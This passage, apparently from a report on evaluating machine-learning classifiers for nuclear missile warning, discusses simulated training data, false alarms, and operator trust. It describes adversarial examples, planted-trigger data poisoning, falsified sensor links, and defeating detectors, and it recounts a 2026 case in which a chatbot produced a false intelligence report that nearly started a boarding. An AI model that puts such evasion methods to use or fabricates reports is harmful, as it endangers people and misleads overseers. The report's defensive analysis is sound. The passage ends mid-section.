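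Satellites have measured plume brightness for many missile types, and tracking radars have observed some foreign warheads during tests, but nobody has measured the combined plumes of a mass launch. An enemy's decoys have been measured only if the enemy released them while someone was watching.

The atmosphere and background are the easiest parts of a simulated attack to check, because satellites record cloud, sunlight and fires every day. Engineers can also insert simulated missiles into real recordings. The sky during a nuclear war is harder to check. Nuclear explosions heat and ionise the air, which can blind or mislead sensors, but no state has exploded a nuclear weapon at high altitude since 1962.

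A sensor model then adds blur, noise and missing readings. Engineers can check this model against the real sensor's recordings of stars and known launches, but those recordings don't show how a sensor network behaves after an enemy has destroyed part of it.

Finally, the program labels every record that came from an attack plan "attack". These labels match what the program generated, but a classifier trained on them can still learn the wrong distinction. Suppose the attacks are simulated, the quiet days come from a real archive, and the simulated noise is slightly too regular. The classifier could get a perfect score by separating simulated noise from real noise. It would then label a real attack "no attack", because the noise would be real. An evaluator can test for this by running simulated quiet days through the classifier. If it reports attacks, it has probably learned to recognise the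 simulator.

### Testing a model on its own simulator

Developers might simulate 100,000 attacks, train a classifier on 90,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. If it detects 99% of the test attacks, they have shown only how well it detects simulated attacks. Its detection rate for real attacks could be lower, because any mistake in the simulator is present in both the training data and the test data, so the test would not reveal it.

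Suppose every simulated missile burns for about 180 seconds, and the classifier learns to ignore anything that burns for less than 100. It will pass the simulated test but miss a new enemy missile that burns for 60 seconds. More runs of the same simulation would not have revealed the problem.

Some simple arithmetic shows what is missing. Let *q* be the share of possible real attacks that the simulator represents well. If the classifier detects a share *d* of those and a share *e* of the rest, its real detection rate is

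*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *e*.

The test measures only *d*, not *q* or *e*. Running 299 simulated attacks without a miss satisfies the rule of three for *d*, but with *d* = 99%, *q* = 50% and *e* = 20%, the real detection rate is about 60%.

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the error would hardly change what an alarm means, but it would make silence much less reassuring. If the chance of an attack that day were 10 in a million, silence would lower it only to about 4 in a million, rather than 0.1 in a million.

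Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning "cannot generate new facts from nothing", and this applies to simulators too. A simulator can reveal consequences that its designers did not foresee, such as two plumes merging when a satellite observes them from a certain angle. This is useful, but these consequences still follow from assumptions the designers chose.

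### Radar images, where researchers could measure the gap

Researchers have measured the difference between simulation and reality in another military task, recognising vehicles in radar images. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes an aircraft's radar receives along its flight path into a picture of the ground. Real training images are scarce because someone has to fly the radar over the right vehicles, which may belong to an enemy.

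The standard collection of real images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), is more than 20 years old. In the usual test, a classifier trains on 3,671 images of ten vehicle types, then identifies the vehicles in 3,203 images taken from a slightly different angle. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) report in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that classifiers trained on the real images reach about 95% accuracy. They caution that the same vehicles stand in the same places in both sets, so a classifier may partly recognise the ground.

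American researchers built a second collection, SAMPLE, to study what happens when the training images are simulated. It pairs each real image with a simulated one of the same vehicle from the same angle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the researchers used photographs to match the doors and hatches of their computer models to those of the real vehicles on the day they were imaged. They checked details down to about 3 centimetres, the wavelength of the radar, but still assumed flat, empty ground and vehicles without dents or dirt. A classifier trained on real images was nearly perfect, but one trained only on simulated images suffered a "dramatic performance hit" on the real ones.

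*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) seemed to have nearly solved the problem. A plain classifier trained on SAMPLE's simulated images classified 64% of the real ones correctly. Adding random noise to the images, switching off random parts of the network during training and making the labels less categorical raised accuracy to 91%.

SAMPLE's makers had shifted the real images so that each vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated one, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and colleagues then made the test slightly more realistic by undoing the shifts and adding differently equipped versions of two vehicles. The best method now scored 49%, or 66% when training included random shifts.

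They also simulated their own training images, much as someone would have to for an enemy's equipment. They used computer models of the vehicles from the internet, but one truck model was 40 centimetres too long, and they mistakenly treated a log on the back of another vehicle as metal. The earlier methods did very badly when trained on these images. Training still ran normally, so the failure "cannot be detected during training".

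Later work, with French defence funding, closed much of this gap. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) compared the original simulator with a newer one that traces the paths of radar waves. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated ground. All scores in the table are for real MSTAR images.

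| Year | Simulated training data | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original simulator, best earlier method | 27% |
| 2022 | The same, with random shifts | 54% |
| 2022 | The same simulator, with many settings varied and images distorted to mislead the classifier | 75% |
| 2025 | Original simulator, improved processing | 81% |
| 2025 | Newer simulator | 86% |
| 2025 | Both simulators | 88% |
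| 2026 | Newer simulator, nine kinds of ground | 87% |

The 2026 paper also directly measures how much circular testing overstates accuracy, although that was not its aim. Camus and colleagues tested their models on simulated images with new angles and new patches of ground, and added small distortions to imitate the difference between simulation and reality. The models averaged 94% on these images, compared with about 87% on the real ones. Someone relying on the simulated test alone would have expected about 6 errors per 100 real images, but the models made about 13.

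Such a gap can arise from a single omission in the simulation. Accuracy on real images was 78% when the simulation left out radar waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. It was 79% when the simulation included the bounces but assumed flat ground, and 82% to 86% when it assumed rough ground. An expert might not have noticed the problem by looking at the images. In the 2025 paper, Camus and colleagues found it hard to tell their simulated images from real ones by eye, yet their classifiers still made many mistakes. An official who accredits an attack simulation because its output looks right would be relying on the same kind of visual check.

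Average accuracy can also hide the mistakes that matter. In 2025 the combined model mistook a fifth of the T-72 tanks for T-62s, which are similar. Counting both as "tank" raises the overall accuracy from 88% to 92%. In attack warning, the similar pair might be a large conventional salvo and the start of a nuclear attack, and those could not be counted as one class.

The researchers could get from 27% to 88% because they used real images to see which changes helped. Camus and colleagues report similar results from a trial on a different radar and different vehicles, in which the team that made the simulated data and trained the models never saw the test data. This is good evidence that their method works on more than MSTAR, but someone else still had the real images needed to compute the score. Developers of missile-warning software could compute such a score for ordinary launches. They have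 no real data from nuclear attacks, so they could not fill in the table's right-hand column for those.

### Ways to make simulated data more trustworthy

The gap between simulated and real data is a stronger objection to validating on simulated data than to training on them. Real data of the wrong kind can be worse for training than simulated data. In 2022, Camus and colleagues trained a classifier on real images of one version of the T-72 tank and tested it on other versions. It recognised 72% of them, compared with 93% when the version was the same. Their classifier trained on simulated images recognised 77% of T-72s. Likewise, a good simulation of Siberian missiles might be better for training than a real archive of Iranian ones.

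Developers can make a model less dependent on any one guess by varying the simulator's settings widely, which researchers call domain randomisation. In the 2022 experiments, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with fixing the background brightness at a bad value, and by 7 points compared with fixing it close to the true value. For an attack, developers could vary the number of missiles, their burn times, the cloud cover and the order of launches. Good results would show that the classifier tolerates variation within those ranges, but people have to choose the ranges and will leave out any weapon that nobody has imagined. If the ranges are wide enough to include anything from one missile to a thousand, some simulated attacks will also be nearly identical to tests or conventional strikes, and the classifier will have to either miss those attacks or raise more false alarms.

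Another remedy is to give the classifier physical quantities, such as speed, acceleration and projected impact point, instead of raw images. The classifier then has less simulator-specific detail to memorise, and the same physical laws apply in simulated and real flights. Evaluators can use real launches to test whether the program computes these quantities correctly. Passing such tests supports the claim that an object is flying like a missile, but it can't show that the missile is part of an attack.

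Engineers can also calibrate the simulator on real launches, adjusting it until its output matches the recordings. They then have to check it on other launches, or the check will be circular too. After their 2025 experiments, Camus and colleagues thought that real measurements were more useful for adjusting simulations and validating models than for training. Calibration can show that a simulated launch of a particular missile resembles a real one, but it doesn't test the interactions in a mass launch, such as overlapping plumes or tracking software running out of capacity.

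A government could also have two teams build simulators independently, then train a classifier on one team's attacks and test it on the other's. A drop in accuracy would show that the classifier depends on some assumption the teams don't share. The two French simulators came from the same company and used the same vehicle models and much of the same physics, yet classifiers trained on them differed by almost 6 points on real images. Without the real images, no one could have established which simulator was better. If two attack simulators disagreed, the evaluator would know that at least one was wrong but might never find out which. Agreement wouldn't show that they were right, because both teams might have relied on the same intelligence report. It would probably help more to have the second team invent attacks that the classifier misses. Any attack they found would expose a definite weakness,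 though failing to find one would prove little.

### The training scenario of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, the American warning system displayed a simulated attack because a technician had mistakenly put a training exercise tape into an operational NORAD computer. The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way to North America, according to a briefing book from the National Security Archive. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The president's airborne command post took off without the president, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

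Accounts differ on how long the error lasted. Air and Space Forces Magazine says NORAD took three minutes to recognise it, the Union of Concerned Scientists says six and the National Security Archive says eight. Even eight minutes would have left time before intercontinental missiles arrived, though perhaps not before missiles from nearby submarines did.

The incident only partly supports Lin's argument that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the tape as a real attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that leaders decided against retaliation when satellite data failed to confirm the missiles shown on the displays. The tape had entered the system after the sensors, so the officers did not have to look beyond the sensor data, as Lin assumes they did.

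Whether an AI would have mistaken the tape for an attack therefore depends on where it got its data. If it had used only data from the NORAD computer, Lin would almost certainly be right. If it had also received data directly from the satellites and radars, one source would have shown 1,400 missiles and the others none, and even a simple hand-written rule could have detected the contradiction. But if the tape had replaced the data from every sensor, no software using only sensor data could have distinguished it from a real attack. An AI that also had access to the exercise schedule might have done so, provided the schedule was correct.

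Training on simulated attacks makes Lin's worry more serious. Training exercises and the classifier's simulated attacks would probably be based on the same intelligence estimates, and might even come from the same simulator. An exercise tape would then resemble the attacks the classifier was trained on, possibly more closely than a real attack would, and the classifier might give the tape its highest score.

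An evaluator can test this without a real attack. They can feed a simulated attack into the system at one point after another, such as the satellite link, the fusion software and the display, and record whether the software reports the contradiction with the data from elsewhere. (An enemy could also insert false data on purpose, and would choose the entry point with more care than the technician did.)

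These tests carry the risk that a simulated attack will be mistaken for a real one, as happened in the 1979 alarm. On March 5, 1980, engineers were running simulation tapes at a new radar site on the American west coast, not yet in service, when the system treated a simulated target as real, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff memo published by the National Security Archive. The GAO judged in 1981 that new arrangements should prevent a repeat of the November 1979 error. In 1985 testimony, it put the cost of correcting the faulty chip, the lax test procedures and the test facilities at more than $16 million.

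Marking every simulated record as a simulation would help operators, but a classifier that could read the mark might learn to rely on it. It might then label every marked attack as simulated and report any other as real, including one from a training tape that someone had forgotten to mark. Engineers therefore have to show the mark on every display and keep it out of the classifier's input.

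## Testing against deliberately false sensor inputs

In November 1979, a technician accidentally fed false data to a warning system. Error rates from ordinary tests are a poor guide to how often such a system would fail if an enemy fed it false data deliberately.

### Random cases and chosen cases

If a classifier correctly labels 99.9% of the tracks in a large and fair test set, an evaluator can expect about one error per 1,000 tracks in use, as long as the mix of tracks stays about the same. But an enemy who can find the inputs that cause errors has no reason to send any others. Against that enemy, the error rate could approach 100%, even though the test result still holds for tracks nobody has tampered with. Longer tests of the same kind don't help, because the rule of three also assumes that nobody picks the cases.

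Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, measured this difference on the MSTAR radar images of military vehicles. Their classifier was 99.6% accurate on ordinary test images. They then simulated the echoes of four corner reflectors placed on and around each vehicle. These reflectors are about 30 centimetres across and send a radar pulse back towards its source. With reflectors in random positions, the classifier misidentified 7.4% of the vehicles it had previously identified correctly. When a program searched for the most misleading positions and angles, that figure rose to 69.1%, so testing only random positions would have underestimated the danger by a factor of nine.

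An adversary can also choose when to fake an attack. In the earlier example of a crisis, with a 1% chance of attack per day, an alarm was about 91% likely to be true. If there were also a 1% chance per day that someone would successfully fake an alarm, that likelihood would fall to about 48%. No trial of the software can measure the chance of a successful fake, because it depends on someone's intentions and skill.

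### Four kinds of interference

Different attackers would probably want the system to make different errors. Falcone and colleagues think a nuclear power comparable to the United States would be more likely to hide real missiles, which would leave the president less time to respond and make a first strike more effective. They expect a weaker state or a terrorist group to prefer faking missiles, perhaps to start a nuclear war between other countries.

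**Physical decoys** are objects that give off real heat or reflect real radar pulses. An attacker might release them alongside warheads so that the defender can't tell which objects are warheads. The defender can still see that an attack is under way, but the decoys can hide its size and targets. A decoy on its own could cause a false alarm, though whoever launched it would risk retaliation. A good decoy can fool both hand-written rules and learned models because it has the same speed and brightness as a warhead. A learned model may pick up subtle differences that no engineer thought of, but only for decoys like those in its training data.

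**Falsifying data in the links** between sensors and software requires no physical object. Deleting tracks can cause a missed attack, and adding them can cause a false alarm. This method works about equally well against rules and learned models, since both process whatever data arrive. Falcone and colleagues also warn that an enemy could plant malicious code in components before the military buys them. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) adds that modernisation may give intruders more software to attack.

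**Adversarial examples** are inputs with small changes calculated to make a classifier err. An attacker with access to the classifier can work out how its score for the right answer responds to each number in the input, then change many of the numbers slightly to lower that score. Tamburrini cites classifiers that mistook a school bus for an ostrich and a model turtle for a rifle, although people would hardly notice the changes. This method would be most useful to a state that wanted to hide an attack, because it controls how its own missiles look. In principle, someone could also make a harmless object register as a missile.

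Learned models are more vulnerable to deliberately false sensor inputs than hand-written rules are. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this weakness was prevalent in deep neural networks, which are classifiers with many layers of adjustable settings, and had no known solution. An enemy who knows a hand-written rule can also evade it, but an engineer can look for the gap by reading the rule.

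**Poisoned training data** cause a model to learn the wrong thing. In one version, the attacker adds examples that always pair a particular trigger with a particular label. The trained model then works normally until the trigger appears, when it could miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Held-out tests probably won't reveal this, because few or none of the test tracks contain the trigger. Poisoning takes patience and access, so it would best suit a state preparing years in advance to hide an attack. Hand-written rules have no training data to poison, but false intelligence could mislead the engineers who write them. False intelligence could also corrupt simulated attack data without anyone breaking into a computer.

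### Experiments on infrared and radar classifiers

No public evidence shows that anyone has fooled a nuclear warning classifier in these ways. Tamburrini argues by analogy with other classifiers, and the closest experiments involve thermal cameras and imaging radars.

The clearest physical test is in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a program to work out how to arrange 36 small patches of aerogel, an insulating material, inside a coat to confuse a detector from any direction. Eight volunteers wore the coat and turned around in front of a thermal camera 3, 5 or 7 metres away. The table shows how often the detector missed them.

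| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7% | 8% |
| Coat with 36 patches placed at random | 27% | 23% |
| Coat with 36 patches in calculated positions | 80% | 77% |

The arrangement of the coat's patches evidently mattered more than the amount of insulation. In simulation, 60 patches were slightly less effective than 36, and the team's earlier work had found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. In weather above about 30°C, the patches were nearly as warm as the body, and the pattern faded.

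Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, digitally altered infrared images so that a detector missed targets an expert could still recognise. To do this to a warning system, an enemy would need access to the data after the sensor had recorded them. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports high success rates in both digital and physical tests, but near-infrared light lies just beyond visible red and differs from the body heat that Zhu and colleagues' camera recorded. Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier infrared work for inconsistent evaluation and proposes a standard set of measures.

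Attacks on imaging radar have only been simulated. Lemeire and colleagues found no physical demonstration by anyone. In their simulations, eight reflectors raised the success rate to 82%, and a single reflector reached 99% when the attacker knew the radar's exact angle. The attacker did not always need the target classifier, since positions calculated against one classifier fooled a different one, AlexNet, 77% of the time. But both classifiers had trained on MSTAR images, and an enemy would not normally have the American archive of missile tracks.

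These tests were very different from missile warning. A warning satellite is about five million times farther from its target than the thermal camera was from the volunteers. At that distance a plume is little more than a point of light, too small to show a pattern like the one in the coat. Lemeire and colleagues simulated an aircraft's radar taking pictures of vehicles 4.5 to 5 kilometres away, but warning radars track objects thousands of kilometres away.

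The input may also be harder to manipulate. An image gives an attacker thousands of pixels to alter, whereas False Track Reduction uses only dozens of features of each track. Physics limits some of those features too, since a missile has to reach a certain speed to land in North America. These are decent reasons to expect warning software to be less vulnerable than image classifiers, but nobody has published a measurement, so an evaluator would have to test this by attacking the actual classifier.

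### What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that changing a given input by less than a certain amount will not alter a classifier's answer. The guarantee holds even for changes that no attacker has tried yet.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved a method that works with any classifier. The program makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. The normal quantiles z_A and z_B are the points on a standard bell curve with shares p_A and p_B of the area to their left. The answer stays the same for any change smaller than

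R = (s/2)(z_A − z_B).

With s = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the quantiles are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

This works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. Suppose there are two classes and the model puts 99% of the copies in the first. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst boundary between the classes is a flat one at right angles to the change. Even with that boundary, a change of 0.3 leaves 87% of the copies in the first class, and the share falls to 50% only when the change reaches 0.58.

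The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the image has 256 levels of brightness, a change of 0.58 could alter one pixel by 148 levels or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each. Larger guarantees are possible, but they cost accuracy. Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

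| Size of change covered | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Certification also takes a lot of computing. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and certifying 50,000 images took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is nearly two minutes per image, although a military service could run many processors at once.

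Because the program estimates the probabilities from a sample, its guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by limiting how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. Its best model classified only 41% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. For changes of up to 1.0, it was correct and certified on 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier model of the same type. Sorting tracks into two classes should be easier than sorting photographs into 1,000, so a missile-warning network may score higher.

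Even a large certified radius would not protect against most of the interference described above. A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a classifier that wrongly reported "no attack" could have a valid certificate for that answer. Adding a convincing fake missile to a record of an empty sky is a large change. If the classifier labelled the fake "missile", the certificate would guarantee only that slightly different versions got the same label. The training tape of November 1979, for example, might well have had a very large radius.

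*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that smoothing typically certifies robustness only within radii smaller than the changes people fail to notice, so even a subtle attack can fall outside the guarantee. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for security, and describe even that limited problem as "largely unsolved".

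### How defenders can respond

Defenders of a warning system have some advantages that the experiments leave out. They can authenticate the links by attaching to each message a code computed with a secret key, so that an intruder without the key can't insert or alter a message unnoticed. They can also compare the result with data from another type of sensor, which an enemy would have to deceive at the same time. And they can keep the classifier and its training data secret.

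Secrecy may matter most against an enemy planning a first strike. Such an enemy could test a trick on its own copy of the software, but it could hardly check whether the trick worked on the real system before staking its survival on it. A group that wanted to cause a false alarm would risk much less, because it could fail several times and try again.

Engineers can also make the classifier itself harder to fool through adversarial training, in which they generate misleading inputs during training and add them to the training data with the correct labels. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that this still works when attackers adapt to it, but that it scales poorly to large models, doesn't generalize to other kinds of adversarial attack and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. For a warning system, that loss of accuracy means more false alarms or more missed nuclear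 attacks when nobody is interfering with the sensors.

Another option is a separate detector for manipulated inputs. Existing defences failed against the attack in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, but a detector built specifically for it achieved an F1-score of up to 99%, which means that at its best it caught most attacks and raised few false alarms. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which attack to look for, and an enemy that learns about the detector may switch to a different attack.

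Many defences have failed when attackers adapted to them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes researchers defeating ten detection methods, then seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, then all thirteen in a later evaluation. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the total number of published defences defeated at more than 50. Most of these had presumably passed their inventors' own tests. An evaluator should therefore give little weight to a defence tested only against attackers who didn't know how it worked.

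The best available test is to have a red team attack the system on the owner's behalf. The evaluator should give the team the code, the training data and a description of every defence, because an enemy might steal them. The team can insert false data at each link, search for small input changes that flip the classifier's output and try to poison a copy of the training set. If it finds no successful attack, the evaluator can report how much access and time the team had, but can't calculate a failure rate from that, because a better team might succeed quickly.

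Some problems would remain even if every defence worked as designed. An authenticated sensor link would still transmit a sensor's reading of a decoy, and it would not have stopped the 1979 tape, which entered the system further along. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites the difficulty of resisting manipulated inputs as one reason governments are unlikely to let machines make nuclear decisions. Keeping the decision with people helps only if they can notice the deception, which they can't if the software has withheld the track.

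## Testing the operators together with the machine

A machine's false alarm does little harm if an operator recognises and stops it. An evaluator therefore has to measure how often the machine and its operators together reach the wrong conclusion. Testing the machine alone can't measure this, even if it performs well.

### What a crew adds to the calculation

Over a million days in calm times, the system in the earlier example would raise about 1,000 false alarms and detect 9.9 of ten attacks. If operators reject nine in ten false alarms and accept 99% of true ones, they forward about 100 false alarms and 9.8 true ones. A forwarded alarm is then about 9% likely to be true, compared with 1% without the operators. If they reject only half of the false alarms, it is about 2% likely to be true.

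The table adds a distrustful crew and the earlier case of a crisis, in which the chance of an attack is 1% per day.

| What the crew forwards | Share true in calm times | Share true in a crisis | Attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | 1% | 91% | 99% |
| 99% of true alarms, half of false ones | 2% | 95% | 98% |
| 99% of true alarms, one in ten false ones | 9% | 99% | 98% |
| Half of true alarms, one in 100 false ones | 33% | 99.8% | about 50% |

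The distrustful crew gives the most reliable warnings but fails to report half of all attacks. No crew in the table reports more attacks than the machine detects, because a crew that only checks alarms can't find an attack that raised none.

These rates have to be measured on the machine's own false alarms. Operators might reject 99% of ordinary false tracks, but the machine also rejects the easy ones. The false alarms that remain are tracks the software misclassified as missiles, and people with the same data would probably make the same mistake. They are also rare. At one per 1,000 days, collecting 30 would take 82 years. If five crews share the shifts, each operator would be on duty for one about every 14 years. The evaluator therefore has to rely mostly on experiments, drills and a few historical cases.

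### Experiments with advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong output or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people using very good but imperfect automation made both mistakes, sometimes against their training.

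In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

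People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people most willing to follow it. Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. These figures are not error rates, because the experiment counted all changes of answer, including sensible ones after correct advice.

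*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring errors. The study gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, civilians switched to the wrong answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for differences such as age and AI background. This is some evidence that military training helps, although the cadets also did better in the practice rounds and took the survey three years after the civilians.

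Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. They describe these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the cadets received AI advice in about 44% of their 1,180 easier rounds, or about 520 rounds, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, and to count keeping the same answer as rejecting the advice. If so, the 8% and 18% figures probably understate how often people give in when a machine wrongly contradicts them.

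The experiments also probably make people look more independent than they would be in a warning centre. Participants formed their own view before they received any advice, but a warning operator may have no view until the alarm sounds. The AI was wrong about half the time, whereas a warning system is right on nearly every day of an operator's career. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Their own experiment could not test whether people overlook a problem when the machine raises no alert, which is how a crew would miss an attack that the software had filtered out.

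Another recent experiment, reported in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), tested how people respond to nuclear threats, but no participant operated a warning system or checked an alarm. The researchers asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, accompanied by different kinds of nuclear threat. They measured how likely participants thought Russia was to carry out the threat and how willing participants were to give in. There was some evidence, though inconsistent, that a threat to launch automatically was more credible or effective than one that left the launch to people. Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

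### Why people miss rare targets

Operators who review tracks, by contrast, have to find a few real launches among many false tracks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool.

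Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation that people searching for something rare demand more evidence before reporting it and stop looking sooner. This reduces both false alarms and correct detections. Later experiments gave conflicting results on how easily the effect can be eliminated. In some, it disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that they had responded too fast. It remained in others that used realistic X-ray images of luggage.

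The effect seems to be stronger for even rarer targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the data came from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%.

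American operators review about 1,200 false tracks for every real event, so real launches make up about 0.08% of what they see, within the range where the players did worst. Software that removed 80% of the false tracks would raise this to about 0.4%. If trained operators respond to rarity as the players did, such a filter would save them time and help them find real launches, provided that it doesn't discard any. This is a good argument for using machine learning to sort tracks, but it doesn't extend to recognising a nuclear attack, which operators would still never have seen.

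### The Patriot shootdowns and Petrov's decision

Early in the Iraq war of 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In both cases the system had misclassified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. The crews had the final say on whether to fire, but according to Horowitz and colleagues, they believed the output of their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community.

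Horowitz and Kahn call the Patriot accidents a complicated cascade of human and machine failures, in which established practice favoured the automated settings. A test of the software alone could have measured how often it mistook aircraft for missiles, but not how often a crew would then fire. Patriot crews have since trained on scenarios like these.

The best-known case of an operator overruling a machine is Stanislav Petrov's response to a false report of five American missiles on September 26, 1983. A siren sounded, a large red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the satellite system's confidence rating was "highest". Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false report.

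Petrov's reasons for doubt, that five missiles were too few and the system too new, relied on knowledge from outside the sensor data. A classifier with only the satellite data would have lacked that knowledge. He also had what he called "a funny feeling in my gut". But his reasons would not always hold. An attack might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, and an operator whose system had worked well for ten years could not doubt it for being new.

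Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, but he had reported a malfunction to his superiors. If the attack had been real, the same reasoning would have led him to make a disastrous mistake. Evaluators should therefore be careful about citing him as proof that a human in the loop makes a system safe. A single success is weak evidence, because even a crew that rejected only one false alarm in 20 would have a 5% chance of rejecting the first one it faced.

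If Petrov had passed on the alarm, the outcome might also have depended on who received it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Its users gave it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. This contributed to a nuclear scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

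### An intelligence error in 2026

In a more recent case, a machine's mistake got past several people. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

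The military planned to intercept the ship. According to some of CNN's four sources, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials checked where the report came from only just before the operation, and found the error. One source said it "almost started a war". The sources are anonymous, the military did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

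The episode is evidence about the people who used the chatbot's output, not about the error rate of warning software, which classifies sensor data instead of generating text. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) emphasises that it happened under direct human supervision. Once the false claim was in the usual format, readers treated it like any other intelligence report. People at a command post could likewise put too much trust in a classifier's guess if it looked like a radar measurement. The officials who stopped the boarding also had time to trace the claim to its source, whereas a warning crew has only a couple of minutes.

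### What drills leave out

Warning crews practise with simulated attacks, and an evaluator can record how often they accept true alarms and reject false ones. But the operators usually know or suspect that it is a drill, so they can accept an alarm without the risk of helping to start a nuclear war. A crew that accepts 99% of true alarms in drills might hesitate during a real attack. If it accepted only 60% of them on duty, the machine and crew together would report about 59% of attacks instead of 98%.

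Drills can also teach the wrong habit. Suppose nine out of ten alarms in a drill represent attacks. An operator who accepts every alarm will be right 90% of the time in the drill, but would be right only about 1% of the time on duty in calm times. Adding more false alarms to the drills would help, but drill writers can include only the causes they have thought of. To prepare Petrov's crew for their false alarm, they would have had to think of sunlight reflecting off clouds.

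On duty, operators experience only days without an attack. In ten years, the example system would raise three or four false alarms and correctly report "no attack" on all the other days. Falcone and colleagues warn that such a record leads to overconfidence. They expect the problem to get worse as people are further removed from the original data, for instance when they see only the system's conclusion and not the radar returns.

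### When operators stop believing alarms

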